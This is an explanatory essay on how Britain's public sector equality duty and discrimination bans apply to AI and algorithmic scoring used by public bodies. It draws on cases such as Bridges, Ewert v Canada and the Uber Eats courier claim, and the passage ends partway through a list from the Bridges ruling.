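# Positive Legal Duties on Regulators and Public Bodies as a Check on Deployed AI

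## What is a positive legal duty, and who is bound by it?

Equality law, also called anti-discrimination law, governs how employers, businesses and public bodies treat people who differ in race, sex, age, disability and similar traits. Most of it consists of bans on discrimination, and a person who brings a challenge under one must show unlawful treatment or an unlawful effect to win. Some countries have added positive duties, which require a body to anticipate harm and to take, or at least consider, steps against it. A body that fails to do so can breach the duty even if nobody proves any harm. Britain's main example is the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which covers public bodies in England, Scotland and Wales. Councils, police forces and government departments now use artificial intelligence to rank, match and flag people. Section 149 does not mention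 software, but the duty applies to these uses as it does to other decisions, such as closing a library.

### One piece of software under two kinds of law

A hypothetical council receives 10,000 claims for housing benefit a year and uses software to score each one for the risk of fraud or error. Officers check the 1,000 highest-scoring claims by hand before paying, which takes about six weeks. The software has no field for sex, but it gives weight to earnings that vary from month to month, and in this council's area more women than men have jobs with changing hours. Officers end up checking 780 of the 6,000 claims from women (13%) and 220 of the 4,000 from men (5.5%). Statisticians and lawyers call this a disparate effect, meaning a measurable difference in a system's results for different groups, whether or not it is unlawful.

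Suppose one of the women in the slow queue sues under the ban. Sex is one of the nine traits the Act covers, which are called protected characteristics. The other eight are race, disability, age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, gender reassignment, and being married or in a civil partnership. She might allege direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Since the software never received her sex, she will struggle to show that her sex was the reason for her score.

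Her better claim is indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. American lawyers call something close to this "disparate impact". *Equality Act 2010 in Public Law Challenges* (Rutledge and O'Leary, 2025) sets out the test in section 19 of the Act. She must identify a "provision, criterion or practice", here the scoring rule, that the council applies to men as well as women. She must then show that it puts women at a particular disadvantage compared with men whose circumstances are not materially different, and that it puts her at that disadvantage too. The council can still win by showing that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is plainly a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether the rule is proportionate.

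To get that far, she needs the 13% and 5.5% figures, which the council may never have calculated. Courts are still dealing with this difficulty. Rutledge and O'Leary cite *Begum v Tower Hamlets*, a 2025 Court of Appeal case about whether a London council's homelessness database discriminated against women. The judges had to consider what the "practice" was, how to use the statistics, and what had caused the disadvantage.

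Under the positive duty, a court would look instead at the council's own conduct before and after it switched on the software. The council should have noticed that a tool for ranking claimants could affect women and men differently. It should have tried to find out whether this one did, perhaps by asking the supplier for test results by sex or by running the software on last year's closed claims. Whoever made the decision should then have considered the answer and ways to narrow the gap, such as dropping the earnings variable, checking fewer claims, or hiring officers to cut the wait to a week.

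If the council did none of this, it is in breach even if the software later turns out to treat the sexes alike. It has probably met the duty if it took all these steps and kept the software for reasons it thought good. The woman in the slow queue may still win her claim under the ban, because the ban applies alongside the duty.

### What section 149 requires

When exercising its functions, a public authority must "have due regard to the need to" eliminate discrimination, harassment, victimisation and other conduct that the Act prohibits; advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not; and foster good relations between them. The rest of the section, reproduced in Leander Neckles's doctoral thesis *The effectiveness of the race and disability public sector equality duties* (2015), explains the second and third aims. Advancing equality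 of opportunity includes removing or minimising disadvantages connected to a characteristic, meeting needs that differ from other people's, and encouraging people to take part in activities where their participation is disproportionately low. Fostering good relations includes tackling prejudice and promoting understanding.

The second aim extends the duty well beyond the bans. The council's 13% might survive a discrimination claim because fraud checks justify it, but the council would still have to consider minimising the disadvantage. The section also allows an authority to treat some people more favourably than others to comply, unless the Act otherwise prohibits that treatment. It covers eight of the Act's nine protected characteristics, leaving out marriage and civil partnership.

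The key term is "due regard", which means the proper and conscientious consideration that the circumstances call for. The Legal Action Group, a charity that publishes legal handbooks, says an authority must look much harder at the effects of closing a care home than at the effects of choosing stationery. The scrutiny needed for software that decides who waits six weeks for rent money is much closer to that needed for closing a care home. Due regard governs how an authority reaches a decision, not the result, so an authority can give full weight to equality and still decide that something else matters more.

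### Who owes the duty

The duty mainly binds the public authorities in Schedule 19 to the Act, a long list that Parliament and ministers have compiled. Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), names local authorities, government departments, schools, health services, the uniformed services, and "regulators, inspectorates and ombudsmen" in *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies* (September 2024). Ministers owe the duty personally when they take decisions, as the UK government's guidance for authorities, *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), explains.

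A regulator that decides how strictly to supervise AI products in its sector is exercising a public function, so section 149 requires it to consider how that choice may affect people of different ages, races or sexes. The duty can therefore indirectly affect many AI systems that no public body runs.

The EHRC's *Specific Duties FAQs (England only)* defines "functions" as everything an authority is required or allowed to do, which includes buying software as well as using it. The EHRC therefore wrote its *AI Guidance* for staff in public bodies who buy, build or adapt AI, decide whether to introduce it, oversee services that use it, or train colleagues in it.

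Courts do not owe the duty when they exercise judicial functions, and Parliament, the devolved legislatures and the General Synod of the Church of England are exempt. Immigration and nationality functions are partly exempt. For these functions, the aim of advancing equality of opportunity does not cover age, religion, or race in the sense of nationality and ethnic or national origin, but the other two aims still apply.

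Under section 149(2), a private firm that exercises public functions must have due regard to the same three aims, but only when exercising those functions. If the invented council pays a contractor to decide its benefit claims, the contractor will normally owe the duty for that work. A company that only sells the council a software licence does not owe the duty, and neither does a bank that scores its own mortgage applicants with much the same model. The bans do apply to the bank, because Parliament extended them to all services, public or private, paid or free.

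The statute does not make clear whether a company that hosts an AI model for a public body, sets its thresholds and sends back only a ranked list is exercising a public function or just selling a product. In April 2025 the UK government asked the public for evidence on how far private and voluntary bodies comply with the duty when they carry out public functions, and how clear it is to them when they are doing so. The public body cannot, however, hand its own share of the duty to the supplier. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a case on police use of live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal described the force's duty as "non-delegable".

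### From the Lawrence Inquiry to a single duty

The modern duty came out of a failed murder investigation. In 1993 a group of white youths killed Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, in south-east London. A public inquiry into the police handling of the case reported in 1999 and found "institutional racism", a failing of the whole organisation rather than of a few prejudiced officers. A ban on discrimination is poorly suited to that kind of failing because it applies only where there is a wrongdoer and a wrongful act.

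Parliament responded with the Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000. Section 71 of the Race Relations Act 1976 had placed a general duty on local authorities alone. The new version required a long list of public bodies to pay due regard to ending unlawful race discrimination, furthering equal opportunity and improving relations between racial groups. The barrister Karon Monaghan, in a textbook passage that the judges in *Bridges* quoted with approval, described the change as "a move from a fault-based scheme". Until then, people were liable only if a claimant could show that they had committed an unlawful act. Now authorities had to consider, without waiting for a claim, whether to change their practices and structures. The bans on discrimination stayed in force, so fault was still a basis of liability, but no longer the only one.

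Neckles dates the race duty from April 2001 and a disability duty from December 2006. The disability duty was more detailed. It required authorities to consider, among other things, the need to promote positive attitudes towards disabled people, encourage their participation in public life, and take account of their disabilities even where that meant treating them more favourably. A gender duty followed in 2007. On 5 April 2011 section 149 replaced all three with a single duty. Changing Places' *What is the Public Sector Equality Duty?* explains that the new duty also covers characteristics such as age, sexual orientation, and religion or belief.

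Labour and the Conservatives disagree about the duty's future. In June 2026 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, called for Parliament to repeal it "in its entirety" while keeping the rest of the Act as a "shield" against discrimination, according to The Week's *Equality guidelines* (2026). This would keep the bans on discrimination and narrower positive duties, such as the one on employers to prevent sexual harassment at work, but public bodies would no longer have a general duty to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics. The Labour government promised to protect and uphold the duty in its October 2026 response to the *Equality law call for evidence*, and said it was considering how to make public authorities engage with it more effectively and consistently.

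### General duty, specific duties and impact assessments

Lawyers call section 149 the general duty. Ministers can add specific duties by regulation to help authorities perform it, and these differ between the three nations. England's are lighter than Scotland's, requiring authorities to publish information each year to show that they are complying and to set themselves at least one equality objective every four years. The *Joint statement from equality stakeholders on the Public Sector Equality Duty* (2026), from the Scottish feminist organisation Engender and its allies, puts the number of listed authorities in Scotland at almost 200 and mentions duties on the gender pay gap, equality outcomes and equality impact assessments.

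An equality impact assessment is a written study of how a policy may affect people with different protected characteristics. Specific duties in Scotland and Wales require authorities to assess impact. Section 149, which sets out the public sector equality duty (PSED), does not, and nor do the English regulations. *Public sector equality duty*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, notes that each organisation may choose how to analyse the effects of its policies. As equalities minister, Badenoch reminded ministers in *Minister Badenoch's Letter to Colleagues on PSED* (2021) that the Act prescribes no specific action to demonstrate due regard. The letter added that the courts and the EHRC had stressed the value of recording the steps a decision-maker takes.

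So the assessment is evidence, and usually the best an authority has. An English council does not breach section 149 merely by having no assessment on file, but it then has to persuade a judge in some other way that somebody considered the matter at the time. A form that an officer filled in after the council had signed the contract proves very little. The EHRC has tried to help authorities meet the duty. *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* (Yara Ali-Adib, 2025), a talk by one of its solicitors, lists a ten-step guide to considering equality in policy-making and six case studies on councils that commission or use AI.

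### Judicial review

The EHRC can enforce the duty itself, but most disputes over it reach a court through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. In England and Wales the claimant must have a sufficient interest in the matter. Groups can also qualify, so a welfare-rights charity might challenge the council's software without finding a claimant who can prove a loss. The claimant must act promptly, and within three months at most, and needs a judge's permission for a full hearing. Rutledge and O'Leary contrast this with a claim under the ban, which goes to the county court, needs no permission, has a six-month limit and can lead to damages. A breach of section 149 does not give anyone a right to damages.

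The duty continues for as long as the authority uses the system, so the three-month time limit is less of an obstacle than it looks for people who may not learn for years that software ranked them. The declaration in *Bridges* covered the police force's use of facial recognition "on an ongoing basis" as well as on the two days when the claimant believed a camera had scanned him.

The judge in such a case examines what the public body did and does not test the software. In *Bridges*, a computer scientist and a manager from the supplier's side disagreed over whether anyone could rule out bias in the product. The Court of Appeal declined to choose between them because that was not its role, and asked whether the police force had made reasonable enquiries of its own. In the invented case, the evidence would be the council's emails, its minutes, any test results it asked for, and the date on its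 impact assessment.

### In what sense the duty can "align" a system

"Aligning" an AI system here means bringing a deployed system's effects into line with equality law, which is narrower than the usual sense among AI researchers of training a model to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Section 149 has no bearing on training as such, and works towards alignment only through the people who buy and run the system. They must look for unequal effects and consider reducing them. Because a court may examine what they did, they also have a reason to keep records.

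The duty does not limit the effects themselves. The Act sets no threshold that would make a gap of 13% against 5.5% too wide. The council could measure the gap, consider the earnings variable carefully and lawfully keep it, provided the result was not itself discrimination. The gap would remain, but the council would now have figures that the next woman in the slow queue could request and use in a claim under the ban.

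## Why do bans on discrimination often miss biased algorithms?

The ban on indirect discrimination is broad enough to cover the invented council's software. A claimant with the whole file could show a judge the 13% and 5.5% figures, and the council would have to defend its scoring rule. But the woman in the slow queue has only a letter about her own claim, and each step of the legal test depends on facts she doesn't have about the software and other people.

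### Proving the claim from outside

To prove indirect discrimination, a claimant whose claim is held for checking must first identify the neutral rule that put her in the queue. Her letter probably says only that an officer is checking her claim, so she may blame the delay on a backlog. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) pointed out that people often cannot tell why an AI system reached a decision about them, which makes it hard for them to judge whether it discriminated.

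If she does learn about the software, she still has to decide which part of it to challenge. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) considers a tool that hides a prediction from the human decision-maker when the model's uncertainty is too high. It treats the uncertainty cut-off as the rule to challenge, because the software applies it to everybody. The council's equivalent is the cut-off that sends the 1,000 highest scores to an officer. She could also challenge the weight on irregular earnings if she knew about it.

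Next she must show that the rule disadvantages women as a group. Suppose a local advice centre notices that 78% of the people stuck in the queue are women. That figure proves nothing without the share of women among all claimants. If women made 7,800 of the 10,000 claims, the software picked out 10% of each sex. If they made 6,000, as in the example, it picked out women at more than twice the rate of men. So she needs to know how many women and men the software scored, including the 9,000 people it let through, who have no reason to complain.

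A claimant can use freedom of information law to ask a council for figures on how its fraud checks affect different groups, but the council may argue that releasing details of the checks would help fraudsters. If the claim concerns race, the council may not have recorded it. The Equality Act shifts the burden of proof to the defendant only once the claimant has established facts from which a court could infer discrimination, and she would need these figures to do that. In the Netherlands, France and Sweden, journalists and campaigners did much of the work of getting such data from welfare agencies.

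The UK Supreme Court removed one obstacle to discrimination claims in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed a Home Office promotion test at lower rates than others, and nobody knew why. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) explains that claimants have to show only that a rule disadvantages their group, not why it does. This helps anyone challenging a model whose makers cannot explain what caused a score. Claimants still need evidence of the disadvantage, which the Essop claimants had in the pass rates.

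Third, she must show that the rule put her personally, and not just women in general, at the disadvantage. The council might reply that it would have checked her claim anyway because she left out a payslip. To answer that, she needs her own score, the cut-off, and some idea of what her score would have been with steady earnings.

The last stage is justification, where the burden of proof is on the council. Sargeant and colleagues stress that a court will ask whether less discriminatory alternatives were available. A council that has never tested any will find this hard to answer. But if the council says that dropping the earnings variable would let through twice as much fraud, only someone with access to the model and the old claims can check this by rerunning the model.

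People inside an organisation are much better placed than rejected applicants to notice a biased algorithm. Zuiderveen Borgesius retells the case of a British medical school that used a computer program in the 1980s to sort applicants. The program had learned from earlier admissions decisions, and it marked down women and people from immigrant backgrounds just as the human selectors had. The bias came to light because two doctors on the staff could see how applicants were treated as a group and reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality. No rejected applicant could have seen the pattern from a single letter.

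Binns and Kirkham add that equality law often goes unenforced because it relies on individuals to sue at their own risk and expense. A six-week delay is serious for someone who owes rent, but few lawyers would take a case worth so little money.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Bans on discrimination act mainly through claims brought after the event. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for harm they have caused with regulating their conduct beforehand. He argued that the choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He had accidents and pollution in mind, and a ban on discrimination differs from accident law in several ways, but both rely mainly on people making claims after they are harmed.

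When the regulated party knows more than the regulator, that usually favours liability over regulation. If a factory owner understands the machinery better than an inspector does, the threat of damages makes the owner use that understanding, while an inspector might write the wrong rule. A council likewise knows its claimants, staff and budget better than any judge or regulator, which counts in favour of the ban. But it may not know how its algorithm treats women and men, because it may never have used its records to calculate the gap. Shavell's worry about ignorant regulators also applies much less to section 149, which prescribes no design or threshold and leaves the council to apply its own knowledge.

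A government department's ability to pay damages also favours the ban. Liability is a weaker deterrent for a firm that would go bankrupt before it had compensated its victims, which might happen to a small software supplier but will not happen to a government department. However, the department pays with taxpayers' money, so an award of damages may not much trouble the manager who bought the software.

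A low chance of being sued can remove the council's financial reason to fix its software. Had the council checked women at the men's rate of 5.5%, it would have delayed 330 of them instead of 780. Suppose that each of the extra 450 suffered £200 of harm, that the law entitled them all to compensation, and that testing and repairing the software would cost £30,000. If everyone sued, the council would owe £90,000 and would save money by fixing the software. If one in ten sued, it would owe £9,000 and doing nothing would be cheaper. In general, the threat of liability gives an organisation a financial reason to make a repair only when the repair costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of a successful claim, which may be close to zero when the score is hidden.

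A ban also takes less work to administer, because courts and lawyers get involved only after something has gone wrong, while a positive duty takes up officials' time on every decision, including harmless ones. This advantage is smaller for software than for most activities. One test of the council's model would cover 10,000 claims a year, whereas the claimants would have to prove their cases more or less one at a time.

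Three of the four factors favour the ban, but they do not outweigh the fourth, because a council's knowledge and ability to pay give it no incentive if it never expects a claim. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, similarly concluded that using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little and injurers too often escape paying.

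### Ewert v Canada

The closest thing to a direct test of the two kinds of law comes from a Canadian prison. The tools were scoring checklists and statistical tables, much simpler than modern AI, but the problem of proof was the same.

The Correctional Service of Canada used five assessment tools to judge whether prisoners were psychopaths or likely to reoffend. The tools had been developed and tested on mostly non-Indigenous people. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He complained in April 2000 that nobody had shown the tools to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. The Service had used his scores in decisions about his security level, escorted leave and parole recommendations.

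According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the prison service admitted that questions remained about its tools and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed Ewert's complaint, saying it was reviewing the tools. Federal courts then rejected his first case as premature because of that review. When he got a trial, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review.

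The trial judge mostly accepted the evidence of Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert. Hart thought the tools were more likely than not to work at least somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias was slight and tolerable or profound.

Because of that answer, all nine judges rejected Ewert's two constitutional claims. His equality claim under section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the closer of the two to a ban on discrimination, required proof that the tools overestimated the danger posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment. He had shown only a risk of this. His claim under section 7, which protects liberty and security of the person, required proof that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with predicting reoffending. Even a tool that predicts reoffending rather badly can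 have such a connection.

His third claim rested on an ordinary statute, section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal had dismissed this claim too, reasoning that Ewert had to prove that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges disagreed. They held that the legal question was whether the service had taken reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information, so Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong. He might need to show some reason for doubt, and he had ample reason. The service had known of the concern since 2000. It had tested other tools on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using them, and research on these five was feasible.

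If the appeal court's reading had stood, the accuracy duty would have worked like a ban on discrimination, and Ewert would have lost every claim for lack of the same evidence.

The majority ruled that if the service wanted to keep the tools, it had to at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert got a declaration that the service had broken the law, but it did not cancel any decision about him. He would have had to bring new proceedings to challenge one. The two dissenting judges thought section 24(1) was about keeping accurate records of details such as a prisoner's age and convictions, and did not require anyone to conduct studies.

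The case is an imperfect comparison for section 149. "All reasonable steps" is a stricter standard than due regard, and the duty concerned accuracy. The majority did, however, read that duty alongside a principle in the same Act that prison policies must respect ethnic and cultural differences. Ewert also had unusually good evidence that the service knew of the problem, but still waited 18 years.

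Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a 2019 study, framed as a response to the case, of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen man who did not reoffend, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For Static-99R, a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools, the result was 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men. The tool's predicted reoffending rates matched the actual rates for Indigenous men, and the researchers found no evidence of cultural bias. Static-2002R, a related tool, did worse, with a result of 0.61 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men. It also overestimated how often Indigenous men reoffended, though the 10-year comparison included only 101 of them.

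Ewert might therefore have lost an equality claim over the first of these tools even if he had had the research. He won under the duty because the service had not done that research. Judging by the research done since, one tool seems acceptable and another does not.

A later Canadian case shows that a known gap between groups may not be enough for a claim under an equality guarantee to proceed. Aileen Michel and another Indigenous woman tried to bring a class action over the Custody Rating Scale, which the prison service has used since 1991 to help set security levels. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Michel v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), the government does not dispute that Indigenous women as a group get higher security classifications than other women. Even so, the lower court refused to let the case go ahead. Law360's *Civil Procedure* case summary attributes this to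 a lack of material facts in the equality claim and a poorly defined class. The appeal court gave Michel one chance to redraft the claim and apply again on the same evidence. No court has yet decided whether the scale is biased.

### The Uber Eats courier

Bans do sometimes work against algorithms, and the best-known British example involved a company that section 149 would not normally cover. Pa Edrissa Manjang was a Black Uber Eats courier in Oxfordshire. The app required couriers to take selfies, which software compared with a stored photograph. In 2021, after repeated checks, Uber removed Manjang from the platform and told him his photographs did not match.

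Manjang brought a race discrimination claim against Uber in an employment tribunal, and the EHRC and the App Drivers and Couriers Union helped pay for it. Uber failed to have the claim thrown out, and in March 2024 it settled with a payment to Manjang. Uber maintained that automated face-matching was not the reason he had lost access to his account. Because the case settled, no tribunal decided whether the software was discriminatory.

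Manjang had several advantages that the woman in the slow queue lacks, including someone else to pay for his case. He knew about the software because his phone kept asking him for selfies. He also knew what it had concluded, and that it was wrong, because the face in the photographs was his own. A benefit claimant whom software marks as a fraud risk cannot point to such a plain error, because the score is only a prediction and it can be reasonable to check an honest person. Manjang could also cite published tests showing that face-matching software often makes more mistakes with darker skin, so his evidence about the group did not have to come from Uber.

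### When the ban gets in the way of a repair

Suppose the invented council wants to close the gap. The simplest fix is to use a different cut-off for each sex. The council checks women who score above 70 out of 100 and men who score above 55, instead of everyone above 62. This produces 600 checks on women and 400 on men, or 10% of each group.

Now a man and a woman both score 60, but the woman gets her money and the man waits six weeks, only because of his sex. That looks like direct discrimination, which an organisation generally cannot justify, however good its motives, unless the discrimination is based on age. Sargeant and colleagues quote Lady Hale, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, who wrote that "the law admits of no defence". The Act allows some positive action to help disadvantaged groups, but Binns and Kirkham describe this exception as limited, and it does not cover positive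 discrimination. The Act treats disability differently by requiring organisations to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people.

Sargeant and colleagues also say that an organisation defending an uncertainty cut-off might have to consider less discriminatory alternatives, including separate thresholds for each group. They were writing about when a model should withhold a prediction, which is less drastic than deciding whom to investigate. Still, a cautious council lawyer could read the ban on indirect discrimination as a reason to try separate thresholds and the ban on direct discrimination as a reason not to.

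European Union law has similar limits. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) traces them through the EU Court of Justice's cases on hiring quotas. In *Kalanke* (1995) the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer still considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it ruled out preferring an adequately qualified woman to a better-qualified man. An algorithm that adjusts scores by group fits badly with these cases because it works automatically and measures merit in decimals, which leaves it unclear whether a woman with 0.90 and a man with 0.92 count as equally qualified. Weerts and colleagues conclude that such adjustments would probably be lawful only as tie-breakers, with a real individual review and a proportionate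 aim.

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs based on race or sex.

The council can still drop the earnings variable, check fewer people or retrain the model. These repairs apply one rule to everybody, but they can be less effective. As Weerts and colleagues note, a model's remaining variables often recreate a link with sex or race, and removing variables can make the model less accurate.

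### The argument for a positive obligation

Weerts and colleagues, a team of lawyers and computer scientists, think that lawyers too often classify such corrections as positive action. Calling a correction "preferential treatment" assumes that the uncorrected system was neutral, and they give three reasons to doubt that it was.

The training data may be wrong about one group. A health system that uses predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need will underestimate the needs of people who have had poor access to care, because little was spent on them. Correcting for this fixes an error rather than favouring anyone. The model may also be less accurate for a small group whose data look different, because training usually minimises errors across everyone. Adding more examples from that group may improve its predictions without making them worse for anyone else, but it can also distort the risk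 scores if nobody adjusts for it.

An agency with accurate predictions still has to decide how to act on them, and statistics can't settle which policy is right. Austria's employment service used a model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and gave less support both to those with the best short-term prospects (above 66%) and to those with the worst long-term prospects (below 25%). Sweden has used similar profiling to give more help to people with the worst prospects.

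On one view, many repairs to biased algorithms are ways of avoiding discrimination, so courts should not subject them to the strict tests for quotas. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, took a similar position in 2023. The dating app Breeze had asked whether it could adjust its algorithm so that users with dark skin or a non-Dutch background were recommended as often as others. The institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

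Weerts and colleagues propose a positive obligation to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An organisation would have to justify what its model predicts if that target is associated with a protected characteristic, take account of differences in accuracy between groups, and justify the policy that turns scores into decisions. They point to the duty on employers to accommodate disabled workers as a model. The proposed obligation would require more than due regard.

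One good objection is that the ban already supplies the obligation, as the Breeze opinion suggests. Binns and Kirkham similarly argue that, in Britain, any organisation would be unwise not to examine its practices in advance, because it is no defence that discrimination was accidental. That is sound legal advice, but it influences only organisations that expect any discrimination to be discovered.

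Weerts and colleagues also acknowledge that data alone cannot show whether a gap between groups reflects bad measurement or a real inequality in society. Correcting bad measurement is prevention, while correcting a real inequality may be positive action. A positive obligation would make the council investigate, but its lawyers would still have to guess whether a repair counted as prevention or positive action. The Court of Justice may also be unwilling to find such an obligation in existing law. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986) it refused to read the equal pay rules as requiring an employer to design its pension scheme around women's family responsibilities, so legislators would probably have to create the obligation themselves.

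Weerts and colleagues want to move from showing that a system has no discriminatory effects towards showing that its operator took appropriate and effective steps. A further objection is that, if this replaced the ban, an operator with extensive test records could defeat a claimant who had proved real harm. Shavell's model suggests keeping both the ban and the duty to take such steps. Weerts and colleagues still want courts to scrutinize repairs, and they warn that their argument does not justify every adjustment that someone labels fair.

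### The American retreat from disparate impact

The United States has been weakening its version of the ban on indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. On 23 April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies, in the executive order "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order's main argument was a version of the repair problem, that employers who fear liability for unequal results will balance their workforces by race, which is itself discrimination.

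The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates job discrimination, decided to close by the end of September 2025 any pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the law against race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money.

The Title VI repeal matters most for public algorithms, because many police forces, courts and prisons receive Justice Department grants. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI's disparate-impact rules, so enforcement depended on the government. If a grant-funded police force's software flags someone more often because of a proxy for race, that person would now have to prove intentional discrimination to win under Title VI. This is close to impossible when the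 software has no field for race and nobody meant any harm.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and some states have their own laws. Derek Mobley, who says Workday's screening software contributed to his rejection from more than 100 jobs, is suing under federal discrimination law. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting Mobley's case in 2024, but claimants like him are now much less likely to get its help gathering evidence. The agency can demand an employer's records before anyone has filed a lawsuit.

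## What did the Bridges ruling require of the police?

In August 2020, Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, won a case against police use of facial recognition under the public sector equality duty. He would have struggled to win a discrimination claim, because no officer had stopped him and he had no figures to show that the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. *Burning Bridges* (Zalnieriute, 2021) describes the case as the world's first successful legal challenge to automated facial recognition.

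### Two days in Cardiff

South Wales Police led Britain's trials of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. The force licensed its software, NeoFace Watch, from the technology company NEC. Between May 2017 and April 2019 it used the software at about 50 public events and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

Officers mount the cameras on a van or a pole. The software picks out each face in the video, turns its features into numbers and compares them with the numbers for every photograph on the watchlist, giving each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. Nearby colleagues may speak to the person only after the officer decides that they do. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking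 for but produces more false alerts. Manufacturers usually suggest a threshold, but most systems let the police change it. When a face triggers no alert, the software deletes its data at once.

Bridges complained about two days in particular. On 21 December 2017 the force parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street, from 8am to 4pm. Its watchlists held more than 900 people, including in effect everyone it suspected of a crime in its area. Bridges says he came within about ten feet of the van before he realised what it was. The software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. On 27 March 2018 the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition, where Bridges had joined a protest. The software produced one match, which was correct, and the police arrested nobody.

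Bridges was not on any watchlist. The force did not dispute that its cameras had recorded him, but the software would have deleted his facial data almost immediately. The two false matches over both days were far too few to show whether the software was biased by race or sex.

### The assessment of April 2017

Squires, Wills and Goulding's *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020), Bridges's written case for the appeal, describes a form headed "Equality Impact Assessment - Initial Assessment" that the force filled in shortly before the trial began. The form asked whether the system could affect people differently by race or sex. The force answered that it could not, because the software did not define anyone's race or sex, and concluded that it did not need a full assessment.

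That answer covers only direct discrimination. Software that applies the same rule to every face may still mistake one Black woman for another more often than one white man for another, perhaps because its developers trained it on few pictures of Black women. The invented council would make the same mistake if it decided that its fraud software could not disadvantage women because the software had no field for sex.

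The word "initial" meant that the force had found nothing it thought worth investigating further, not that a fuller study would follow. The force had not updated the form when the case came to trial 25 months later.

### The first judgment

Two High Court judges, sitting as a Divisional Court, dismissed the whole claim in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019) on 4 September 2019. They found "an air of unreality" about the equality argument, reasoning that in April 2017 the force had no specific reason to suspect that NeoFace Watch worked less well for women or ethnic minorities. Even in 2019, they said, there was no firm evidence that it did.

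Bridges's expert witness, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, explained that the accuracy of facial recognition depends heavily on the photographs used to train it, and that bias was a feature of common systems. But he could not say anything specific about NeoFace Watch because he had not seen its training data. The judges called it "mere speculation" to argue that the force should have gathered information about possible unequal effects. They were also reassured that an officer checked every match and that a police constable's analysis of the trial results had found no bias.

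This reasoning came close to reducing the positive duty to a ban on discrimination. It required Bridges to have evidence of bias to show that the police should have looked for it, and only the police and their supplier could get that evidence. Canada's Supreme Court had rejected much the same reasoning in Ewert's case the year before.

### The appeal

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the equality ruling on 11 August 2020. The judges stressed that Bridges was not alleging that the software was biased and had brought no claim under the bans on discrimination. They also accepted that there was no evidence of racial or gender bias in this product. But they thought the High Court had put "the cart before the horse" by relying on that, because the positive duty exists to stop public bodies from missing relevant information by accident. Megan Goulding, one of Bridges's lawyers, concluded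 in her slides *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2021) that public authorities cannot rely on a lack of evidence to meet the duty.

The judges took their principles from *Bracking*, a 2013 case about the government's decision to close a fund that helped disabled people to live independently. The Legal Action Group's *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* explains that the government breached the duty because nobody had drawn the minister's attention to the possible harm to disabled people, or to her own legal duties. The judgment in that case summarised the earlier law, and the *Bridges* judges picked out six points:

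- An authority must fulfil the duty before and at the time it considers a policy.
- It must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind. Ticking boxes is not enough.
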